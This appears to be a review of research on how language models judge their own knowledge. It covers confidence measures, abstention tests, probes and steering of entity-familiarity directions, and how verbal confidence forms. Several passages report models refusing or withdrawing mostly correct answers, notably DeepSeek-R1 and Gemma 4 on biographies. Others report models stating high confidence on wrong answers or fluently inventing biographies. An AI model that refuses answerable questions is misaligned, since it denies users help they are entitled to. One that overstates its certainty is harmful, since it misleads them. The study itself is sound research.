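The M-ratio does not distinguish between causes of lost evidence. Both noise in the confidence judgment and a standard for "confident" that shifts between trials lower it. It also becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested it and sixteen other measures on six datasets from people doing two-choice tasks. All seventeen measures fell, as they should, when Rahnev corrupted a few of the confidence ratings. But many depended strongly on how well people did the task, and most had poor test-retest reliability.

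Open questions pose a more basic problem. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't present two possibilities to distinguish, so there is no type 1 d′ to divide by. Cacioli explains that if a researcher treats "right" and "wrong" as the two possibilities, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is near 1 for any model. An earlier version of Cacioli's own paper made this mistake, and the survey by Liu and colleagues still repeats the M-ratios from that version. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) stays closer to the original design by having models make a judgment first and then rate its chance of being correct.

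Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The measure is the proportion of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known. It does not require normal distributions or a pair of possibilities. Model A scores 0, and Model B scores about 0.12. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on TriviaQA.

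These scores predicted how much each model would gain from *abstention*, declining to answer when it does not know. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for Llama-3-8B-Base, which had the highest score, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest. Gemma was still more accurate, but it gained less from abstention. However, the comparison covers only four models, and the ordinary ROC area ranked them in the same order.

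The same paper also shows how much all these measures depend on marking answers correctly. Its earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic marker had been rejecting correct answers inside longer sentences, which lowered the scores of wordy models most. It rejected 53% of the answers that human markers accepted from one model and 26% from another. With better marking, Mistral-7B's measured accuracy rose by 13 points, and it fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The trade-off between accuracy and informative confidence weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions.

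### How the way of asking changes the result

A model's confidence can come from several places. Cacioli used the probability of the answer itself, averaging the logarithm of the probability over its tokens:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the *k*th token, given everything before it. This measure gives a fine-grained scale, but it partly measures fluency, since a correct answer in unusual words gets a low probability. It also can't be used for commercial models whose developers don't release the probabilities. Park and colleagues' *D* also uses probabilities, but of a verdict on the model's knowledge rather than of the answer. The third option, which is the most common for commercial models, is to ask the model for a number.

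Liu and colleagues found almost no systematic comparisons of these methods, so it isn't safe to compare scores from different methods.

When models state their confidence as a number, they tend to reuse a few values. Dai and Wang asked six recent models for their confidence from 0 to 100 on school and university questions, mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

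The models' confidence reports seemed to partly reflect a tendency to produce certain numbers. When Dai and Wang defined 60 as "no confidence" and 100 as certainty, the reports still clustered near the top of the range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, most reports were still multiples of five, and one model, Qwen3-30B, gave numbers well outside the scale 21% of the time. Round numbers are common in training text, which could explain this tendency.

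Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. Calibration error fell for all six models, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. They also report that the M-ratio rose for all six and for a seventh model they added as a check, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. These ratios should be treated with caution because Dai and Wang derive d′, as well as meta-d′, from the confidence reports, a practice Cacioli faults, and because their formula for meta-d′ is the one for type 2 d′.

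The cut-off for high confidence may also have contributed. It was set at 90% of the scale, which leaves one number above it on a scale of 0 to 10, two on 0 to 20, and ten on 0 to 100. The experiment does show that the same model, answering the same questions, can look more or less self-aware depending on the scale it is given. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless all the models answered on the same scale.

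### Batteries of tests

Two larger projects from 2026 tried to avoid relying on a single question format by observing what models do with their answers. Together they covered models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the rankings below are already dated, but the measurement problems still apply.

In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Cacioli had twenty models answer 524 items in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning, and keep or withdraw each answer. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the percentage of right ones. Five models kept nearly all their answers, while DeepSeek-R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in each of five areas, although almost all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than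 right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39 points.

Accuracy and this score ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came first for accuracy and ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. This is not good evidence that knowing more makes models worse at monitoring, because the score combines sensitivity with the *answering threshold*. A model that keeps every answer scores zero even if its confidence is highly informative. Very accurate models also make few errors to measure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points in one area, where its accuracy implies that it got only two of the 88 items wrong. Cacioli ran each test once per model, and notes that moving the cut-offs between the profiles by five points would reclassify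 about half of the models.

Models that were good at judging their answers afterwards did not reliably ask for help beforehand. In one task, models could answer directly, take a hint for half the credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, even though it was the best at withdrawing its errors later.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested sixteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama, on 5,000 questions in eight areas. Wang gave the models the same questions in five formats, in which they could bet points on an answer, skip the question, choose between an easier and a harder question, call on a tool or an expert, or simply reply. In the last format, Wang counted expressions of doubt. The models then worked as agents on 597 tasks, each combining skills from two areas. Wang counted a failure each time a model went ahead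 on its own with a part of a task in one of its weaker areas and got it wrong.

| What the model was given | Failure rate in weaker areas |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60.0% |
| Its own scores from the earlier tests | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program that took over the decision | 14.3% |

Accuracy predicted these failures better than what Wang calls the calibration gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers without betting. The correlation with failure was −0.39 for accuracy and −0.12 for the gap, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that self-knowledge matters little for an agent, because the gap ignores the size of the bets and so doesn't measure self-knowledge in the sense used so far. Accuracy also has a built-in advantage as a predictor,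 since a right answer can never count as a failure.

The drop to 14.3% also comes partly from how failures are counted. The outside program diverts work in the model's weak areas, and diverted work can't count as a failure by the model. A fairer test is whether more of the work gets done correctly. When Wang assumed that whoever received the diverted work would get it right about half the time, overall success rose from 37% to 48%.

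## How language models recognise a name, and why recognition is not knowledge

When behaviour can't show whether a model registers what it doesn't know, researchers can look for a signal in its hidden states. In the best-studied example, a model's hidden states after it reads the name of a person, film or town differ depending on whether the name is familiar from training.

### Directions for known and unknown names

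In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They had Gemma 2, an open model from Google, complete facts about each one, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

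To find where the difference lay, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d<sub>j</sub>* is a direction, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is how active that direction is. For any one token, most of the *a<sub>j</sub>* are zero. The dictionary comes from ordinary text without labels, so nobody had told it to separate known names from unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues gave each direction a score:

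$$s_j = (\text{share of known names with } a_j > 0) - (\text{share of unknown names with } a_j > 0)$$

They scored each direction on the four kinds of name and kept the one whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out directions that worked for only one kind, such as films. They found a direction for unknown names in the same way, with the sign reversed. The best directions were in the middle layers. The known-name direction was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-name direction was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

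They then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The unsteered model refused some of the questions, and adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom the unsteered model had declined to discuss. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction made refusals much rarer.

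The dictionary came from the base model, yet its directions changed what the chat model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training reused an existing distinction. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. Such examples would only need to link refusal to a signal that pre-training had already produced.

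Recognition also affects retrieval. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and some of them carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, so the same signal seems to influence both whether the model answers and how much it retrieves.

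Other groups have found similar directions. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions linked to inventing facts about unknown entities and used them to change a model's behaviour. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a single direction in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, that separated known from unknown names with an ROC area of 0.81.

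### A refusal that is on by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines a question about a person. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces this work for general readers. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a copy that was easier to interpret, built from *features*, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable topic or situation. They could then calculate which active features strengthened or suppressed which others.

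One test case was the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable prediction for ordinary text. When a user asked the same question in a conversation, the Assistant apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a sports figure.

At the start of that reply, features related to sport make the model more likely to name one, while a competing group of "can't answer" features makes it more likely to apologise. Features that are active in every conversation between a user and the Assistant switch on the "can't answer" features, even without evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

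When a prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features. This group suppresses both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The model therefore needs no separate detector of ignorance, because it declines by default unless it recognises the name.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they boosted the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

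A circuit like this can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, the model refused to answer.

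These are case studies of a few prompts in one model, and some results did not fit the proposed circuit. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

### Famous athletes and invented championships

The Karpathy case suggests that a model can recognise a name without knowing the facts. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both recognition and knowledge in Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that were plausible in Polish. For people, the prompt was the Polish for "Who is …? Answer in one sentence."

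Brzezinka read the models' activity at the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed. One measure was how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of neuron *i*, then

$$p_i = \frac{u_i^2}{\sum_j u_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The concentration is 1 if a single neuron is active and 0.001 if activity is spread evenly over a thousand. The hypothesis was that a familiar name would concentrate activity in fewer neurons than an unfamiliar one. The entropy of the same shares is a similar measure. Neither measure needs training, but Brzezinka also trained an ordinary probe.

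The table gives the results for athletes. The ROC areas show how well each method separated famous names from invented ones, using the better of the two untrained measures. The last two columns count the famous athletes the model described correctly in all five answers.

| Model | ROC area, untrained measure | ROC area, probe | All five correct, strict marking | All five correct, lenient marking |
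|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Familiarity could be read almost perfectly even from the smallest model, which described no athlete fully correctly under strict marking. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict marking was somewhat too harsh, because the marker, Claude Opus 4.8, was not told to excuse answers cut off at the length limit. The lenient marking excused them, and the number of answers marked correct still rose steeply with model size.

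The high ROC areas partly reflect an easy contrast and the choice of the best layer from dozens. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure, including the choice of layer, the areas rarely exceeded about 0.7, well below the real results. The odd spelling of invented names probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the untrained measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with areas of 0.97 to 1.00. They separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, at 0.70 to 0.82, so spelling or plausibility may still contribute. *PhantomBench* (2026) likewise reports that models behave much the same on non-existent concepts as on rare real ones.

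The familiarity signal was far less useful for telling which answers about famous athletes were right. For the 11B model, the untrained measures reached 0.68, no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word. The probe reached 0.93, but the smaller group had only nine athletes, and results for the other models were inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, did better, at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But the comparison is uneven because Brzezinka applied that method to all 126 athletes, including invented ones, for whom no description could be right.

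### Two refusals in 2,520 answers

The four Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about people who were obscure or did not exist. Only two answers were refusals, both from the 11B model, and only one was hedged.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from admitting ignorance, so Brzezinka gave the same prompts to two of Google's Gemma 4 models. The 12B model refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller model did not refuse consistently for any athlete. The 12B model's refusals show that the prompt permits refusal, so Bielik's failure to admit ignorance must have another cause, most likely its post-training.

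A follow-up by Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, extended the comparison to twelve models from four families. It used a new set of 1,200 real Polish names, sorted into ten bands by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. In the Polish-adapted families, Bielik and PLLuM, the probe's familiarity score rose with page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which have no special focus on Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11.

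Further training on Polish text seems to be responsible, since it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another without changing their design. Familiarity in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the text the model was trained on.

Brzezinka tested the largest model of each family and found no refusals in 1,600 answers from Bielik, PLLuM or Qwen3. Gemma 4 refused to answer about real people 52% to 64% of the time, depending on their profession, but about cities only 3% of the time. Its refusals thus reflect caution about biographies as well as unfamiliarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split between models that often answered "unknown" and models that always produced a confident-looking biography.

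To test whether familiarity influences Gemma's refusals, Brzezinka steered the 12B model along the line between its average hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure and invented ones. A push towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. A push towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal, and strong random pushes turned the output into gibberish.

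The probe doesn't show that Bielik uses the signal, so this isn't enough to call the model a case of monitoring without control. Changing the familiarity direction in Gemma changes refusals, but Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make a Bielik model refuse. Bielik's later layers may receive the signal and still favour an answer, or they may not use it at all.

### How far refusals depend on the signal

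A strong enough push may change behaviour through routes that the model does not normally use. Ferrando and colleagues' pushes were about twice as long as the hidden state. In one example, the unsteered model answered Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. A push weaker than their usual one made it refuse to answer, and a much stronger one made it describe a footballer called Leo Barnhart instead.

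Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the published directions at strengths that occur naturally. They first reproduced the original effect, using strong steering to raise refusals about unknown names from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-name direction to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

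They also paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the direction's activity from one prompt to the other. The result is a fraction of the natural difference in refusals:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{refusals on known names with the unknown value} - \text{refusals on known names}}{\text{refusals on unknown names} - \text{refusals on known names}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that this one number accounts for the whole difference. The unknown-name direction scored 0.12 and the known-name direction 0.05. Copying in the opposite direction removed 0.07 and 0.20 of the difference. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

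Che and Li also tested 500 pairs of names in which a common name and a rare one refer to the same thing. One video game, for example, is called both "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. When Che and Li copied the entire hidden state from the common name into the prompt with the rare one, accuracy rose by almost as much. Copying only the activity of the known-name direction had no effect. The hidden state at the name therefore contains the information that matters, but the single direction that Ferrando and colleagues identified carries little of it.

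Directions drawn between the average hidden states for known and unknown names did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the unknown value reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, installing it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. Llama may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy has little effect.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between detection and refusal. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe separated invented places and things from real ones perfectly, but steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model fabricate more. Steering along a detection direction based on the model's output vocabulary worked better, reducing fabrications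 from about 70% to 40%. This detection direction was about 83 degrees from the direction that favours words of refusal.

Galeone and colleagues found almost the same angle in the base model, and they take this as evidence that the gap dates from pre-training. But they calculated both directions from the table that converts hidden states into words, so the result may show only that post-training barely changed that table. They also found that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

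These results weaken the claim that one direction controls refusal, but not the finding that models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Brzezinka's steering of Gemma 4 is somewhat less open to the objection about strength. By the formula in the follow-up study, the push that abolished refusals was about 13% of the hidden state's length, and the push that made them universal was about 39%. However, Brzezinka applied the pushes at every token and measured their effects on the same athletes used to derive the direction. How recognition normally affects refusal in that model has not been established.

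### The parallel with cue familiarity

The Karpathy error resembles people's response to the Yale question, where a familiar name produced a false feeling of knowing. Familiarity is still a useful guide for models, as it is for people. In Bielik 11B, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least-viewed names to 68% for the most-viewed.

In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, people search their memory seriously only when a question seems familiar. Similarly, the attention heads in Gemma 2 that retrieve facts attend more to a name the model recognises. The similarity is in function rather than process, since people can search for several seconds and notice what comes to mind, while the heads work in a single pass through the layers.

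The strongest human evidence comes from experiments in which Reder, Schwartz and others made questions more familiar without changing people's knowledge of the answers. The parallel with models is weaker here because the model studies mostly compare names that differ in both familiarity and how much the model knows about them. Ferrando and colleagues defined a known name as one about which the model could recall facts, so their direction may reflect knowledge as well as familiarity. People who had practised 25 + 39 were also misled by the familiar numbers in 25 × 39, whereas "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name direction despite its resemblance to a famous title. This single, chosen example suggests that the model's signal can respond to the whole name and not just to its parts.

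People in these experiments also reported their judgments, while in models the researcher usually reads the signal. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name direction made "Yes" only slightly more likely, so the model's reports about its knowledge are at best weakly linked to the signal researchers can read inside it.

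## How a language model arrives at confidence in an answer

A model can judge the question before it answers, and can also judge its answer once it has produced one. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, examines both kinds of judgment in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. It calls the probability that the model knows the answer, judged from the question alone, P(IK), short for "I know". P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct.

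### Judging the question and judging the answer

To obtain P(True), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and matched accuracy poorly. Twenty worked examples made it much better calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For example, when the model evaluated "James Monroe" as the third US president, the prompt also showed that it had answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice.

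The model needed training to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model, through an added output, to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing passages from stories.

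P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, P(IK) averaged 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it averaged 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) therefore contains a little information about the particular model.

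P(IK) resembles the quick feeling of knowing that Reder studied, which comes before a memory search. P(True) resembles confidence in a retrieved answer, which in Nelson and Narens's account determines whether a person says it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also collects ratings before and after a model solves a problem, calling the first "feeling of knowing" and the second "judgment of learning". The second label fits poorly because psychologists use it for predictions of later recall, like those students made about Koriat and Bjork's word pairs.

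### Competing accounts of a stated rating

Chatbot users don't see P(IK) or P(True), but they can ask the model how sure it is and get a number or a phrase such as "very likely". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model forms this rating and what the rating is based on.

A language model might work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, which is the *just-in-time* account. The *cached retrieval* account is that the model evaluates its answer automatically and stores the result in its hidden states, where it can retrieve it at later tokens.

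Research on human and animal decisions offers two accounts of what confidence is based on. In a *first-order* account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. For a language model, that signal is the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. In a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation that draws on partly different information. A typist who notices a wrong keystroke immediately after making it seems to make such an evaluation.

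Whether a model's confidence is cached is independent of whether it is first-order. For example, a model could store a copy of its token probabilities, and its confidence would then be both.

### Following a rating through Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. It answered questions from TriviaQA and got 77% right. For each question, the researchers then gave it a new prompt containing, in order, the question, its answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon.

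The experiments focus on two tokens, the line break and the final colon, and the model produces its rating at the colon. A hidden state can depend only on the text up to its own token, and the request for a rating comes after the line break, so any confidence stored at the line break must have formed before the request.

To steer the model's confidence, the researchers took the 25 correct answers it had rated highest and the 25 it had rated lowest, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction. Because all 50 answers were correct, the direction reflects confidence rather than correctness. Pushing the hidden state at the line break along this direction raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same push worked best at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final colon, and had no effect at the token just after the line break. The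 pushes were 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used for name recognition. These results are evidence against a purely just-in-time account, but a push can create a signal that isn't normally there.

In the next experiment, which used patching, the researchers took 200 high-confidence answers and replaced the input for each answer token with an average. This removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's confidence ratings dropped to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The line break therefore carries enough information to raise the rating without access to the answer.

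To test whether the model normally relies on the line break, the researchers noised it, replacing the hidden state there with an average from 100 other prompts, half with high ratings and half with low ones. This partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that the model uses the line break but does not rely on it alone.

The line break might hold only the content of the answer, leaving a later token to work out the confidence. To test this, the researchers moved the line break's hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence. The answer's words alone would not explain them, but a full summary of the other question and its answer might.

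The researchers then blocked particular attention connections between tokens to see which ones mattered. For this they used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (a control) | about 10% |
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% |
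| From the line break to the answer | about 20% |

Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model does not seem to recompute confidence from them at the colon. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer had its largest effect at layers 22 to 28, while blocking attention from the colon to the line break had its largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Information about confidence thus appears to pass from the answer to the line break, then to the colon, where the final layers turn it into a rating.

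In the longer prompt, blocking the connection between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the information can also travel through the hundred or so tokens between them. Half of the ratings changed when the researchers prevented every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, but only 20% changed when they let the line break attend to it. The line break can therefore relay much of the information by itself.

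Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence forms automatically as the model answers. They argue that showing the model its answer again gives the same hidden states as letting it write the answer. But hidden states depend on all the preceding text, and the rating prompt opened by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had given earlier. That opening may itself lead the model to evaluate the answer. The experiments show directly that confidence forms before the model reaches the request for a rating, but not that it forms the same way in ordinary conversation.

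### A separate evaluation of the answer

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings they could predict from token probabilities, and how much more they could predict by adding the hidden state at the line break:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{probabilities + hidden state}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}$$

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest, together explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings. The hidden state explained another 38%. Steering, patching and noising also had no effect at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word. The rating therefore reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

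A separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. In the same data, the answer's average log-probability predicted whether it was right with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the stated rating.

In a follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma whether its own answers were correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence Gemma had stated earlier reached 0.74, and a probe of its activations at the line break, before the request to check the answer, reached 0.89.

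One explanation is that producing an answer is like recall and checking it is like recognition. A person may fail to recall a name yet recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. Similarly, the model has the whole answer available at the line break that follows it, so it can assess how well the answer fits the question.

On an open question, the most probable answer may have only a 20% chance of being right, so a first-order system that relied on this probability alone could still conclude that it was probably wrong. The paper's claim that such a system could never detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is by definition the one it found most probable, therefore goes too far for open questions. The better evidence for a separate evaluation is that the model's rejections of wrong answers don't follow the token probabilities.

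The follow-up also found that the line break is not essential for detecting errors. Averaging out its hidden state had no effect unless the researchers also disrupted the last token of the answer, so the two tokens seem to hold overlapping information.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggested that models may not form a second-order evaluation unless someone prompts them to. Gemma, however, seems to form one before it reaches any such prompt.

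The evaluation can begin even earlier if the prompt already contains the possible answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice questions was readable just before it answered, but not at the end of the question, before the options appeared. This fits the idea that the model evaluates candidate answers, whether it produced them or read them.

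Most of this evidence comes from short answers without written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and on Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In Magistral, patching and swapping the line break still affected the rating, but averaging it out did not. Information about confidence built up during the written reasoning and was about as readable at the end of the reasoning as at the line break, so the model probably had other copies to use. The experiments require access to hidden states, so all of these models are open, and it is unknown whether the leading commercial models form their ratings in the same way.

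### The gap between internal and stated uncertainty

*Faithful expression of uncertainty* means that a model's stated confidence matches its internal uncertainty. Calibration instead compares stated confidence with how often the model is right. A model that has learned a popular misconception and states it with certainty can be faithful but wrong. If a model would give a different birthday for the same person on every attempt but presents one as certain, it is unfaithful even if that date happens to be correct.

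To test faithfulness, researchers need a measure of internal uncertainty that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. One such measure is *semantic entropy*, the basis of Farquhar and colleagues' method for detecting arbitrary answers. The researcher samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, then

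$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten sampled answers all have the same meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles Koriat's theory that people's certainty comes from how consistently the same answer comes to mind. The measure misses errors that a model repeats every time. It also takes a lot of computation, since each question needs many answers.

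A probe takes less computation because it needs only a single attempt. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with stated confidence in two reasoning models. They trained the probe on TriviaQA to predict, from the hidden state between the written reasoning and the final answer, whether the answer would be right. They then also applied it to three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

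| Question set | Right answers | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models and all four sets, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. On the hardest set, Qwen was right 7% of the time but still expressed high confidence.

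These ratios exaggerate how much more information the probe gives about an answer. Xi and colleagues fitted the probe to records of right and wrong answers, which sets its numbers at roughly the right level, but they did not correct the stated ratings this way. The probe's success on the other three sets shows that this fitting does not fully explain the result. The gap was smaller for separating right answers from wrong ones, because stated confidence ranked answers much better than it estimated their probability of being right. On EntityQuestions, Qwen's ROC area was 0.91 for the probe and 0.81 for stated confidence.

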